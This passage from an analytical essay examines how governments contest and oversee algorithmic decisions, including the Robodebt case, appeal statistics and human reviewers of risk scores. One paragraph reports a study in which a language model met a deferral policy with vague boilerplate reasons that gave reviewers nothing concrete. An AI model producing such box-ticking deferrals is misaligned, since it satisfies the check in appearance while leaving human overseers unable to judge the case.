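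Secrecy also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A Universal Credit claimant who receives two monthly paychecks in one counting period can explain the mistake only if they know how the system counts income. People cannot object to a hospital using cost as a proxy for medical need if they think its software measures need directly. Some laws give people a right to an explanation partly for this reason.

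But challenging a proxy takes different information from gaming it. Patients have to know the goal and the label to argue that cost is a poor measure of need, but to raise their scores they would have to know which features count and by how much. In Kenya, people in the hidden condition knew what the app was trying to guess, and the ordinary rule's error was only about 3 percent higher than in weeks without rewards ($3.78 against $3.66). An operator can probably publish its goal, its label and the evidence that links them without making its scores much easier to game.

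The conflict is sharper when people want to challenge their own scores, because they need to know which facts counted. Disclosure is fairly safe if those facts are hard to fake, if everyone can change them about equally easily, or if changing them also serves the goal. The benefits office could tell claimants that it compares their reported earnings with employers' records, since this gives them a reason to report correctly. Secrecy is easier to justify when a fact is easy to fake and a mistake would do serious harm. The office might reasonably hide which patterns in bank details suggest identity theft, at least while fraudsters get few chances to test the rule. It would still have to show those patterns to somebody who could check whether they also flag honest people.

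Hiding a rule from the public does not stop staff who already know it from gaming it. In Colombia, local officials had learned the formula. English hospital managers had to know their targets to meet them. The answers that cast doubt on the official figure came from patients, who gained nothing from a good one.

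## What an appeal can and cannot correct

People often know something about their own case that the operator's records leave out. For example, a Universal Credit claimant who receives two paychecks in one counting period knows that each covers a different month. One way to get that information to the operator is an appeal, which is a request by an affected person to have one decision reconsidered.

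Contestation is broader than an appeal and covers any challenge to a decision or to the rule behind it. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) describes contestability as the ability to question AI decisions and seek redress or review. According to *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders, people can contest a single output of the software, a decision somebody made with its help, or the whole system, and others can do so on their behalf.

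An explanation tells a person how the operator reached a decision, but changes nothing by itself. In machine learning research, recourse means a change the person could make to get a better decision next time, such as saving another $200 before applying for a loan. Recourse may help the applicant, but it doesn't change the lender's rule.

A claimant who tells the benefits office that she earned $900 in March, not $9,000, is contesting one decision, and the office can settle the matter by correcting her file. If she argues instead that discrepancies in a file are a poor sign of overpayment, she is contesting the rule, and the office might have to rank all 10,000 claims again.

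What an appeal can correct depends on what the reviewer is allowed to reconsider. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, describes two kinds of review of their decisions in *Learning from merits review* (2024). A tribunal makes a fresh decision on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never had. A court usually considers only whether the agency acted lawfully, and sends an unlawful decision back to the agency. A tribunal can therefore set aside a bad proxy in the case before it, but the agency can keep using it for everyone else.

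### What one appellant can find out

Appeals work best against regressional failure. A claimant whose score is too high by chance can prove it with the right payslips, without knowing how much error other people's scores contain. The other failures are harder for one person to prove.

| Failure | What one appellant could show | What it would take to prove a fault in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | The record is wrong about them | A comparison of proxy and goal for many people |
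| Regressional | Their own score is too high or too low | An audit of high scores chosen at random |
| Extremal | They have 16 employers and owe very little | Audits of many similarly unusual cases |
| Causal | What the decision did to them | Outcomes for similar people who were treated differently |
| Adversarial | They reported honestly | Audits of people who may have gamed the score |

A Black patient whom the cost score ranked too low could have shown a doctor how ill they were, but not that White patients with the same score were healthier. Discovering that required the records of nearly 50,000 patients. Most patients ranked too low would not have known there was anything to appeal, since a hospital does not normally write to patients it has not chosen for a program.

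Sometimes no individual record is wrong. In the two police districts with equal crime, every incident recorded in District B happened, so nobody there could win an appeal by correcting the file. The error is that officers in District A did not record some incidents. An applicant who was refused a loan cannot prove that they would have repaid it. And people who benefit from an error have no reason to appeal.

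When places are limited, a successful appeal can also take a place from someone else. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyzes agencies that serve categories of people in order of priority until resources run out. Within the category where they run out, everyone has an equal chance of getting one of the remaining places. Suppose a housing program has 100 places, with 80 people in its top category and 40 in the second. Those 40 compete for 20 places, so each has a 50 percent chance. If someone from a third category wins an appeal and moves to the top, 19 places remain and the chance falls to 47.5 percent. The appeal may well have put the right person first, but it slightly lowers the chances of 40 people who had no part in it, including any whose need the score had also understated.

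### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose an agency's software stops payments to 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. Of those 300, 18 appeal, and so do 7 of the other 700. The reviewers uphold 16 appeals, all from people whose payments were wrongly stopped.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | 25 / 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Success rate of appeals | 16 / 25 | 64% |
| Decisions overturned | 16 / 1,000 | 1.6% |
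| True error rate | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Errors corrected | 16 / 300 | 5.3% |

Appeal statistics do not measure how often the agency is wrong. The agency can truthfully say that 97.5 percent of its decisions went unchallenged and 98.4 percent stood, while a critic can truthfully say that it loses nearly two appeals in three. The success rate of appeals overstates the error rate because people with a good case were six times as likely to appeal as people without one (6 percent against 1 percent). The share of all decisions overturned, 1.6 percent, understates it because most of the people wronged did not appeal.

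The same appeal figures could come from a much better system. If the software had wrongly stopped only 18 payments, and all 18 people had appealed, the agency would still have received 25 appeals and lost 16. Its error rate would have been 1.8 percent, and it would have corrected 89 percent of its errors. Even if every ruling is right, the appeals show only that between 16 and 991 of the stops were wrong, because nobody has examined the other 975.

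A falling appeal rate is just as ambiguous. If the agency doubled the length of its appeal form and half as many people appealed, it might overturn 8 decisions instead of 16. This would look like an improvement, though the agency would be making as many wrong decisions as before and correcting half as many. An agency that helped people to appeal would seem to be getting worse.

To estimate the error rate, the agency has to examine decisions that nobody appealed. In a random sample of 100 of those 975 cases, it would find about 29 errors, give or take nine. Appeals are more useful for identifying the kinds of error that occur. If 12 of the 16 successful appellants had irregular work, the agency has good reason to check how the software handles irregular work, though this does not prove that such workers suffer most of the errors.

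### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated income check to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The Department of Human Services ran the program, which became known as Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits.

That law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Human Services estimated fortnightly income. The department's system spread a person's yearly pay evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove they had not under-reported. If they didn't prove this, it demanded repayment.

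Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the second half. They correctly report no income for those 13 fortnights. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 of income to each fortnight of the year. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified version of the real rules), the person appears to owe all $6,500 they received, although they owe nothing.

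Average income could differ from fortnightly income, and the way Human Services chose its cases made this problem worse. The system did not flag people with steady jobs who reported honestly, because they showed no discrepancy. It flagged people who had under-reported and honest people whose earnings fluctuated, for whom averaging does not work. Students were especially exposed, as The Conversation points out, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

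Officials had warnings about averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services had previously used averaging only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that their income was regular. In 2014, the department's analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. Lawyers at Social Services advised the same year that such debts might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

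These errors became debts because recipients had to disprove them. The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60 percent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. The system could not distinguish someone who had moved, was ill or had lost their payslips from someone with no defense.

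The Department of Human Services also misread its results. About 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 percent an error rate, which the department denied. Both figures are poor measures of accuracy, because the 80 percent included debts based on averaging alone.

### Why winning appeals did not stop it

Some of the people who appealed won. In several rulings in 2016 and 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. On March 8, 2017, it ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Terry Carney, who had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly reached the same conclusion. The New Daily (2023) reports that Carney also found that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt.

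Human Services accepted these results in the individual cases but kept the rule. The Royal Commission that later investigated the program found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted by The Canberra Times. The department did not appeal the March ruling, and according to Carney it never appealed any ruling that a Robodebt was unlawful, although it usually appealed quickly when an important policy was at stake. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Without one, other recipients had little chance to learn that people like them were winning.

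The department itself did have an overview of the tribunal's Robodebt cases. Its national manager of appeals sent the chief counsel a summary in April 2017 and an update in May, but she had not read the March ruling. Asked why, she told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023). Neither department had a system for identifying important rulings.

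Outside scrutiny also failed at first. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the program complied with the law. Nine years later the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

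The courts were a greater threat because a judgment could have settled for everyone whether averaging was lawful. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt five days after she filed. The Royal Commission found that the government tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on averaging. A concession can help the person who gets it and still protect the rule, since it leaves the court with less to decide.

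In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averages alone, and a class action began the same day. The program closed in June 2020.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and described severe distress among people the department had wrongly accused. Some of the people the department pursued died by suicide, and the mothers of two young men gave evidence about their sons' deaths. The Commission called the program a massive systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

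The sums below are in Australian dollars. The Attorney-General's Department's summary gives the budget figures, Mortgage Business gives the total of unlawful debts, and The New Daily gives the amount recovered. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the amount of compensation.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings the government budgeted for | $4.77 billion |
| Savings delivered | $406 million |
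| Running, suspending and unwinding the program | $971 million |
| Unlawful debts, raised against more than 400,000 people | $1.73 billion |
| Money wrongly recovered from 381,000 people | More than $750 million |
| Settlement payments distributed in 2022 | About $112 million |
| Additional compensation approved in June 2026 | $475 million |

The program therefore had a net cost of about $565 million before the latest settlement. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Even under this collective remedy, each person had to register by March 6, 2026, to claim the new compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

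The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that agencies identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings on benefits. These last two proposals address the problem that winning a case does not necessarily change the rule.

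When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, none of them still had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions. In August that year, the tribunal cast doubt on another method Social Services had used to divide earnings between fortnights. The department announced in October that it would keep reviewing the affected debts according to its own reading of the law.

### Who manages to contest

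A person can contest a decision only if they know about it, and a duty to inform people may give them little to act on. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish rules that let a government see what its systems are doing from rules that let affected people challenge a decision and get it corrected. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and examined 49 policy documents from 19 American states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this instruction states that it creates no enforceable right, so someone who never receives a notice cannot use the document to demand one.

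People also need to understand the decision. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that refuses driving licenses to teenagers whom a model rates as risky. The teenagers may appeal, but nobody can tell them which of the many facts about them led to the refusal, so they have nothing to rebut. To challenge the model itself, people would need to understand the measures of its performance, and *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* cites earlier research which found that citizens can struggle to do so.

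Low fees do not remove these barriers. Appeals about Australian benefits are free, and a typical case involving Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, took 16 weeks in 2023–24. Yet the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that people may lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek a review, and many appear without a lawyer. Robodebt wrongly took roughly $2,000 on average from each person who paid, a lot of money for someone on benefits but too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

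Many people depend on help to contest a decision. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala and colleagues studied how people pursued land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They found significant barriers to contesting decisions, which people often overcame with the support of lawyers or nonprofit staff. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a review of policy submissions, reports proposals to let lawyers, government bodies and other groups contest decisions on a person's behalf. Some proposals would also let people contest discrimination against a group, or the design of an algorithm, including its training data and decision rules.

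Besides filling in forms, a representative can spot patterns across cases. A legal aid office with 40 similar clients may recognize a faulty rule that each client takes for a personal mistake, but this does not give the office the power to change the rule. Australian welfare organizations complained about Robodebt to ministers and senior officials from early on, and the Royal Commission found that the government ignored or dismissed them.

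### Testing many reports together

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical way to find such patterns. People who believe a system has harmed them report it to a shared database, which records features such as their age or type of work. The database's managers then test whether any group files more than its share of the reports.

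Let μ₀ be a group's share of everyone the system decides on, and μ its share of the reports. The test looks for groups in which

μ > βμ₀,

where β is a chosen multiple, such as 1.75. A group could pass this test because its members suffer more harm or because they report harm more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit, b, on how many reports the group files per actual harm, compared with the population as a whole. The group's rate of harm is then at least β/b times the average. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person.

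Suppose people with irregular work receive a fifth of all debt letters but file half of all reports. Their share of the reports is 2.5 times their share of the letters. Even if they file twice as many reports per wrong debt as the average recipient, they must receive wrong debts at least 1.25 times as often as the average recipient, which no single appellant could establish.

With stronger assumptions, the method can also estimate how many people in a group the system harms. Let t be the reporting rate of group members who suffered harm and f the rate of those who did not, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population. If t is greater than f, the share of the group that suffered harm is at least

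(β − f) / (t − f).

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, this is 50 percent, but the result is sensitive to these assumptions. If t were 3, it would be 25 percent, and neither t nor f can be determined from the reports alone.

Reports arrive one at a time, and anyone who repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually see an excess of reports that is due to chance. Dai and colleagues use tests that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks, and they correct for testing many groups. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm, with only a fraction of the data first used to identify them. This suggests that the method can find a pattern early, but it is weaker evidence that it would find a problem nobody suspected.

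The method also has the same main weakness as appeals. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but files half as many reports per harm, its share of the reports will match its share of the population, and the test will not detect the disparity. People who are ill, move often or fear the agency could easily underreport in this way. Because the test compares groups, it would also miss a rule that harms everyone equally. And it requires data on the makeup of the whole population, which in the case of a private lender may have to come from the lender.

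Pooled reports would probably have been useful against Robodebt, where wrong debts were concentrated among people with irregular earnings and many of them complained. They would have done little for patients who never learned that they had been passed over because of a cost score. When the method finds an excess, it shows that something is wrong, but identifying which part of the rule is to blame still takes an audit.

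### Whether contestation removes the savings

Wang and colleagues argue that giving people adequate opportunities to contest decisions undercuts the efficiency that makes predictive systems attractive. Whether they are right depends mostly on how many more errors the software makes than the people it replaces.

An agency may save money by automating decisions only because most of the people it wrongs do not appeal. Suppose a decision costs $50 when a caseworker makes it and $2 when software does, and each appeal costs $600. The software saves $48 per decision before appeals, so the savings disappear if it leads to 8 more appeals per 100 decisions than caseworkers would. In the earlier example, 1,000 decisions led to 25 appeals. If nobody would have appealed the caseworkers' decisions, those appeals cost $15 per decision and reduce the saving to $33. If all 300 people who were wronged had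 appealed, along with the same 7 others, appeals would have cost $184 per decision, and the software would have cost $136 more per decision than caseworkers.

An agency can afford to let everyone appeal if its system is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, and all 20 people appealed along with 7 others, the agency would still save about $32 per decision. The saving also depends on how many mistakes caseworkers would have made. If they would have wronged 250 people, and all of them would have appealed, then 300 appeals against the software would be only 50 more. Those would add $30 per decision, and the agency would still save $18. The argument by Wang and colleagues is therefore strongest against inaccurate systems and those that replace people who made few mistakes.

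Robodebt partly supports this argument. The government had expected people to resolve discrepancies online, but this part of the system failed, and the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. It also overestimated the number and size of the debts. However, the $971 million cost includes suspending and unwinding an unlawful program, so it does not show the cost of handling appeals against a lawful one.

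Not every appeal costs $600. A phone call may be enough to correct a wrong date. Changing a faulty rule is the cheapest correction, because it prevents errors that would otherwise need separate appeals. If Human Services had stopped averaging after the tribunal's ruling of March 2017, it would have ended the practice more than two and a half years earlier.

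## Whether official reviewers catch a failing proxy

Many operators also put an official between the score and the decision, such as a caseworker who checks a flagged claim, a judge who reads a risk score or a manager who approves a dismissal. An appeal depends on the affected person to notice a problem and object, but these reviewers don't, and they can act before the decision does any harm.

Reviewers may also know things that nobody entered into the software. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A table of past behavior gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies on a Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will put the chance near zero. In the benefits office, a caseworker might learn from a phone call that a claimant's "second job" is a duplicate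 entry for the first.

A broken leg is a fact about one person, but to catch a failing proxy, a reviewer has to notice that the score keeps going wrong for a whole group of people. Reviewers can learn this from experience. For example, an inspector who has checked 50 flagged claims from warehouse temps and found nothing wrong will start to doubt the flag. But the doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues could examine their patients, and they still did little to correct a score that predicted cost instead of need.

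Reviewers also tend to see only the cases a score selects. The benefits office's inspectors can clear a claimant the score wrongly flagged, but they never open the other 9,900 files. At the hospital, a very sick patient with low predicted costs might never come up for discussion.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who works from the same data as the software will often repeat its mistake. A patient who has had little care will have a thin medical file as well as a low predicted cost, so a doctor who reads only the file may agree that the patient needs little help. The doctor's review then looks like a second opinion even though it relies on the same evidence.

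When a language model passes a difficult case to a person, its written reasons may be much of what that person reads. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, tested how useful such reasons are. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a written policy and 300 invented banking cases, and let it defer cases to a person. In 27 percent of its deferrals, the model failed to name concrete details of the case or to explain why they prevented a decision. It could satisfy the policy by writing that "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation".

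Judging from the reported margin of error, the 27 percent is based on only about ten deferrals. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7 percent when fixed rules took over the clear-cut cases, but those rules used templates that were guaranteed perfect marks. About 41 percent of the deferrals that the model still wrote were empty. A program graded the text, and no human reviewer tried to use it. The test therefore shows that a model can hand over a case without describing what is wrong with it, but not how often this happens in a bank.

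Time is another obstacle. Suppose one score in ten is wrong, and a careful check takes an hour and catches half of the wrong ones. The office then needs an average of 20 hours to find each error. An inspector who has to clear 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each and will find a smaller share of the errors.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that approval replaces judgment when signing a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor kept the final say but depended on officials who chose which documents reached him and drafted his replies. An inspector who receives a ranked list, a summary and a proposed decision is in a similar position. This can happen even if the inspector is diligent and honest, because signing saves time and usually leads to the same decision as checking the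 record.

An office can make things worse by judging its reviewers on the same proxy. If inspectors' performance ratings depend on how many fraud cases they record, an inspector who clears most flagged claims looks unproductive, even though a good reviewer would do the same when the score predicts fraud poorly. The inspectors' findings also become labels for the next model, so its training data reflects their incentives as well as claimants' behavior. Niu recommends that the people who decide whether a proxy is acceptable be independent of the team that optimizes it and able to block a release.

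### What oversight policies assume

Many governments rely on human reviewers to make automated decision systems acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term.

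An agency can get around the first kind of policy by having somebody sign off on each decision. The second and third kinds assume that people can tell when to overrule the software, and most of the research that Green reviews suggests they can't. People, including experts, tend to defer to automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. They may overlook a problem because no alert appeared, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

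American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, but mostly to jail people whose scores were low enough for release. They are also often harsher toward Black defendants than toward White defendants with the same score. Yet the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges could decide how much weight to give them.

Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad system to junior staff. Reviewers may also be worse at questioning a proxy than at catching a wrong score. In the Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, nearly all the expert analysts accepted their AI agent's choice of outcome measure.

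Even a fairly good reviewer can do more harm than good if the software is usually right. For example, a reviewer who overturns 60 percent of wrong scores and 10 percent of correct ones will overturn more correct scores than wrong ones if fewer than one in seven scores is wrong.

| Wrong scores per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Correct scores overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
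| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |

This reviewer helps only if more than one score in seven is wrong. If fewer are wrong, the reviewer adds more errors than they correct, so an agency has to measure both the system and the reviewers to know whether review helps. It also has to decide what counts as a wrong score. If it judges scores against the label, and the label is a bad proxy, a reviewer who correctly overrides a score will appear to be adding an error.

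### Screening calls about children

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best-known evidence that reviewers can improve on a score. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. Workers consider the score when they decide whether to investigate the report, or "screen it in".

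Removal is a questionable proxy for harm because the agency itself plays a large part in it, and a child can suffer serious harm without being removed. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that the tool's main failure of participation happened during procurement and design, before any community engagement began. Green reports that the county responded to concerns about the tool by saying that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions".

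Cheng and colleagues (2022) analyzed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the disparity between the screen-in rates of Black and White children would have been 20 percent. The workers reduced it to 9 percent. They said they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.

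This is a serious counterexample to Green's argument, because these were professionals making real decisions over several years, and they corrected the tool in the direction its critics would want. Green also acknowledges an earlier evaluation in which staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Call screeners and judges may act differently because they know and fear different things. A call screener learns what the caller reported, which the tool's data may not include. A judge can expect blame if someone they release commits a crime, but seldom hears about a person who was jailed unnecessarily.

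But a smaller disparity doesn't establish that the decisions were better. That would take a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the agency's actions, as removal does. Without one, nobody can tell whether the workers spared Black families needless investigations, missed children in danger, or did some of each. The study also can't show that the tool made the workers' decisions fairer, because it compares them with decisions in a hypothetical county that always follows the algorithm, not with those of workers who have no algorithm. And because the workers' corrections didn't change the label, a new worker who trusted the score more would bring back some of the disparity.

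### When rules predict better than people

An older line of research suggests that agencies should give reviewers less discretion. Meehl argued in 1954 that a statistical rule would predict people's behavior at least as well as an expert who had the same data. In one of the earliest tests, in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each Illinois prisoner had, and compared the results with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. Among the men each method expected to succeed on parole, Burgess was right for 86 percent and the psychiatrists for 85 and 80 percent. Among expected violators, Burgess was right for 51 percent and the psychiatrists for 30 and 51 percent. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

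Recht cites two later reviews of such comparisons. In the first, which covered 136 predictions, the rule was clearly better in 46 percent and the expert in less than 6 percent, and the two performed about equally in the rest. In the second, which covered 48, the rule did better in 52 percent and the expert in 10 percent.

Recht accepts these results but argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee them. Both sides have to answer a multiple-choice question from the same machine-readable data, and a judge then averages their scores over many people. Let p be the predicted probability of an outcome for one person, and let y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A common way to score the prediction is

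(p − y)²,

where lower is better. If a share q of the people with identical data have the outcome, the prediction with the lowest average error for all of them is p = q. A rule that has learned the past rate will therefore be hard to beat, provided that the future resembles the past.

Suppose 100 claims look identical in the benefits office's data, and 30 of them would receive the fraud label. A rule that predicts 30 percent for each claim has an average squared error of 0.21. An inspector who predicts 10 percent for half the claims and 50 percent for the other half, chosen at random, has an expected error of 0.25. But if the inspector phones the claimants, she may be able to sort them into two groups of 50, one with 25 fraud labels and one with 5. Predicting 50 percent for the first group and 10 percent for the second lowers the error to 0.17.

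In Meehl's contest, the rule would also get the results of the phone calls, and the inspector would lose the advantage. But in a real office, nobody may have recorded those results. So the research on rules is strong evidence against letting reviewers reweigh facts the software already has, but weaker evidence against letting them add new ones. Meehl argued that an expert who claims to recognize special cases should have to prove it with a record of successes. This seems right for an agency that makes thousands of decisions, because it has no other way to tell insight from prejudice.

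The result also depends on what y measures, because a comparison between people and a rule cannot expose a bad proxy if that proxy is used to score them. In the simple model of the health score, a White patient with 9 units of need costs $9,000, and a Black patient with 10 units costs $8,000. A doctor who puts the Black patient first has ranked the two correctly by need but not by cost. If the hospital scores its doctors by how well they predict cost, this doctor scores worse than the software for judging need correctly.

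Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of metric determines which procedure is best. Recht also warns that people who constantly defer to rules can lose their expertise. An agency's reviewers could start out better than the software at judging cases and lose that advantage after some years of signing off on its decisions.

### Failures that stay out of sight

If reviewers approve bad decisions, fewer people outside the agency may learn that anything is wrong. Niu looked for signs of this in ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported AI failures. Niu mainly tested whether a country's score on a United Nations index of online government services predicted whether the database contained any incident for that country the following year. Niu compared each country with itself over time, which removed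 the effects of lasting differences between countries, such as their legal systems.

A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability of any recorded incident. With only 80 observations, this could be due to chance (p was between 0.05 and 0.10). A second version of the analysis met the usual standard of p < 0.05, but it could use only 48 observations from six countries. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so the data contain fewer separate index readings than observations.

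Niu presents this as a plausibility check and concedes that the countries with better online services may have had fewer failures. An agency that hides its errors can have the same clean record as one that fixes them. The database also covers AI failures of every kind, and the analysis has no information on how officials reviewed decisions. The analysis is therefore compatible with Niu's account of approval replacing judgment, but barely tests it.

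The practical proposals don't depend on the panel. Niu suggests that welfare software log the data it used for each case, the data it retrieved but left out, and the reason for each omission. For high-stakes decisions, the reviewer would have to ask for further evidence or write down a reason before approving. The log could help an inspector find a payslip that the software had left out, but not one that the agency never collected. The extra steps also take time, and unless the office reduces caseloads, reviewers may rush their written reasons just as they rushed their signatures.

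### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI system that relies on this kind of review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the model helps select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a claim is correct. The department said that staff would make all decisions, while researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

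A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and how the results differed between groups. The written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), says the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It lists Targeted Case Reviews among the department's measures against fraud and error but does not mention the test or give any results by group. The two statements can both be true, since a review is not yet a fraud investigation, though that distinction may not reassure a claimant who has to prove that a claim is correct.

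The reviews affect many people whose claims are in order. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a briefing by the child poverty charity CPAG, reports that the department expected about 30 percent of reviews to find something incorrect, so about 70 percent would find nothing wrong. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), who interviewed 22 reviewed claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the program to reach millions in the coming years.

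An older DWP model gives some idea of what staff can contribute. Since 2021 the department has used it to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. An employee reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected.

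The department also compared the model's flags with its staff's decisions. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, but that those flags were less likely to be correct. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

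The staff who cleared older claimants one at a time could not see this pattern, but it became visible when somebody added up their decisions. Providing this kind of evidence may be the most useful way individual review can help catch a failing proxy. It works only if reviewers are free to disagree with the flag and the agency analyzes their disagreements. The agency also has to know which groups people belong to, and age was the only legally protected characteristic for which DWP could fully measure the potential for discrimination.

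The finding on nationality is harder to interpret. Equal rejection rates could mean that the flags were equally accurate for both groups, or that staff gave foreign claimants less benefit of the doubt. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats a rejection as proof that the flag was right. The department could learn more by mixing randomly chosen, unflagged requests into the same queue without telling staff which were which. If staff rejected a request more readily when they believed the model had flagged it, that would be evidence that they were deferring to the model. The decisions on unflagged requests would also help the department estimate how many bad requests the model misses.

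### Justifying a system before its use

Green proposes moving the main check from individual decisions to the system as a whole. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the agency relied on human reviewers as a safeguard, it would also have to provide evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

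This would put the choice of proxy in front of people with the time and data to examine it. Allegheny County would have had to defend removal from home as a measure of harm, instead of leaving each call screener to allow for its faults. DWP would have to show that its staff can recognize a wrong flag, not just say that they make the final decision.

Under the proposal, an agency that can't yet prove its case has to fall back on its staff's unaided judgment, which the studies Recht reviews suggest is often less accurate than a simple rule. People who would have benefited from a good system go without it while the agency gathers evidence. The requirement therefore makes most sense where a wrong decision does serious harm or is hard to reverse, as Green's focus on high-stakes decisions implies.

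Approval before use also comes too early to catch some failures. An agency can find a mismatch between a proxy and its goal by comparing them in old files. But claimants haven't yet reacted to the new score, inspectors' choices haven't yet shaped its data, and reviewers haven't yet grown used to agreeing with it. DWP had to compare flags with its staff's decisions to discover the problem with older claimants. An approval would need to expire unless the agency repeated that comparison at regular intervals.

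## The argument for participatory oversight, premise by premise

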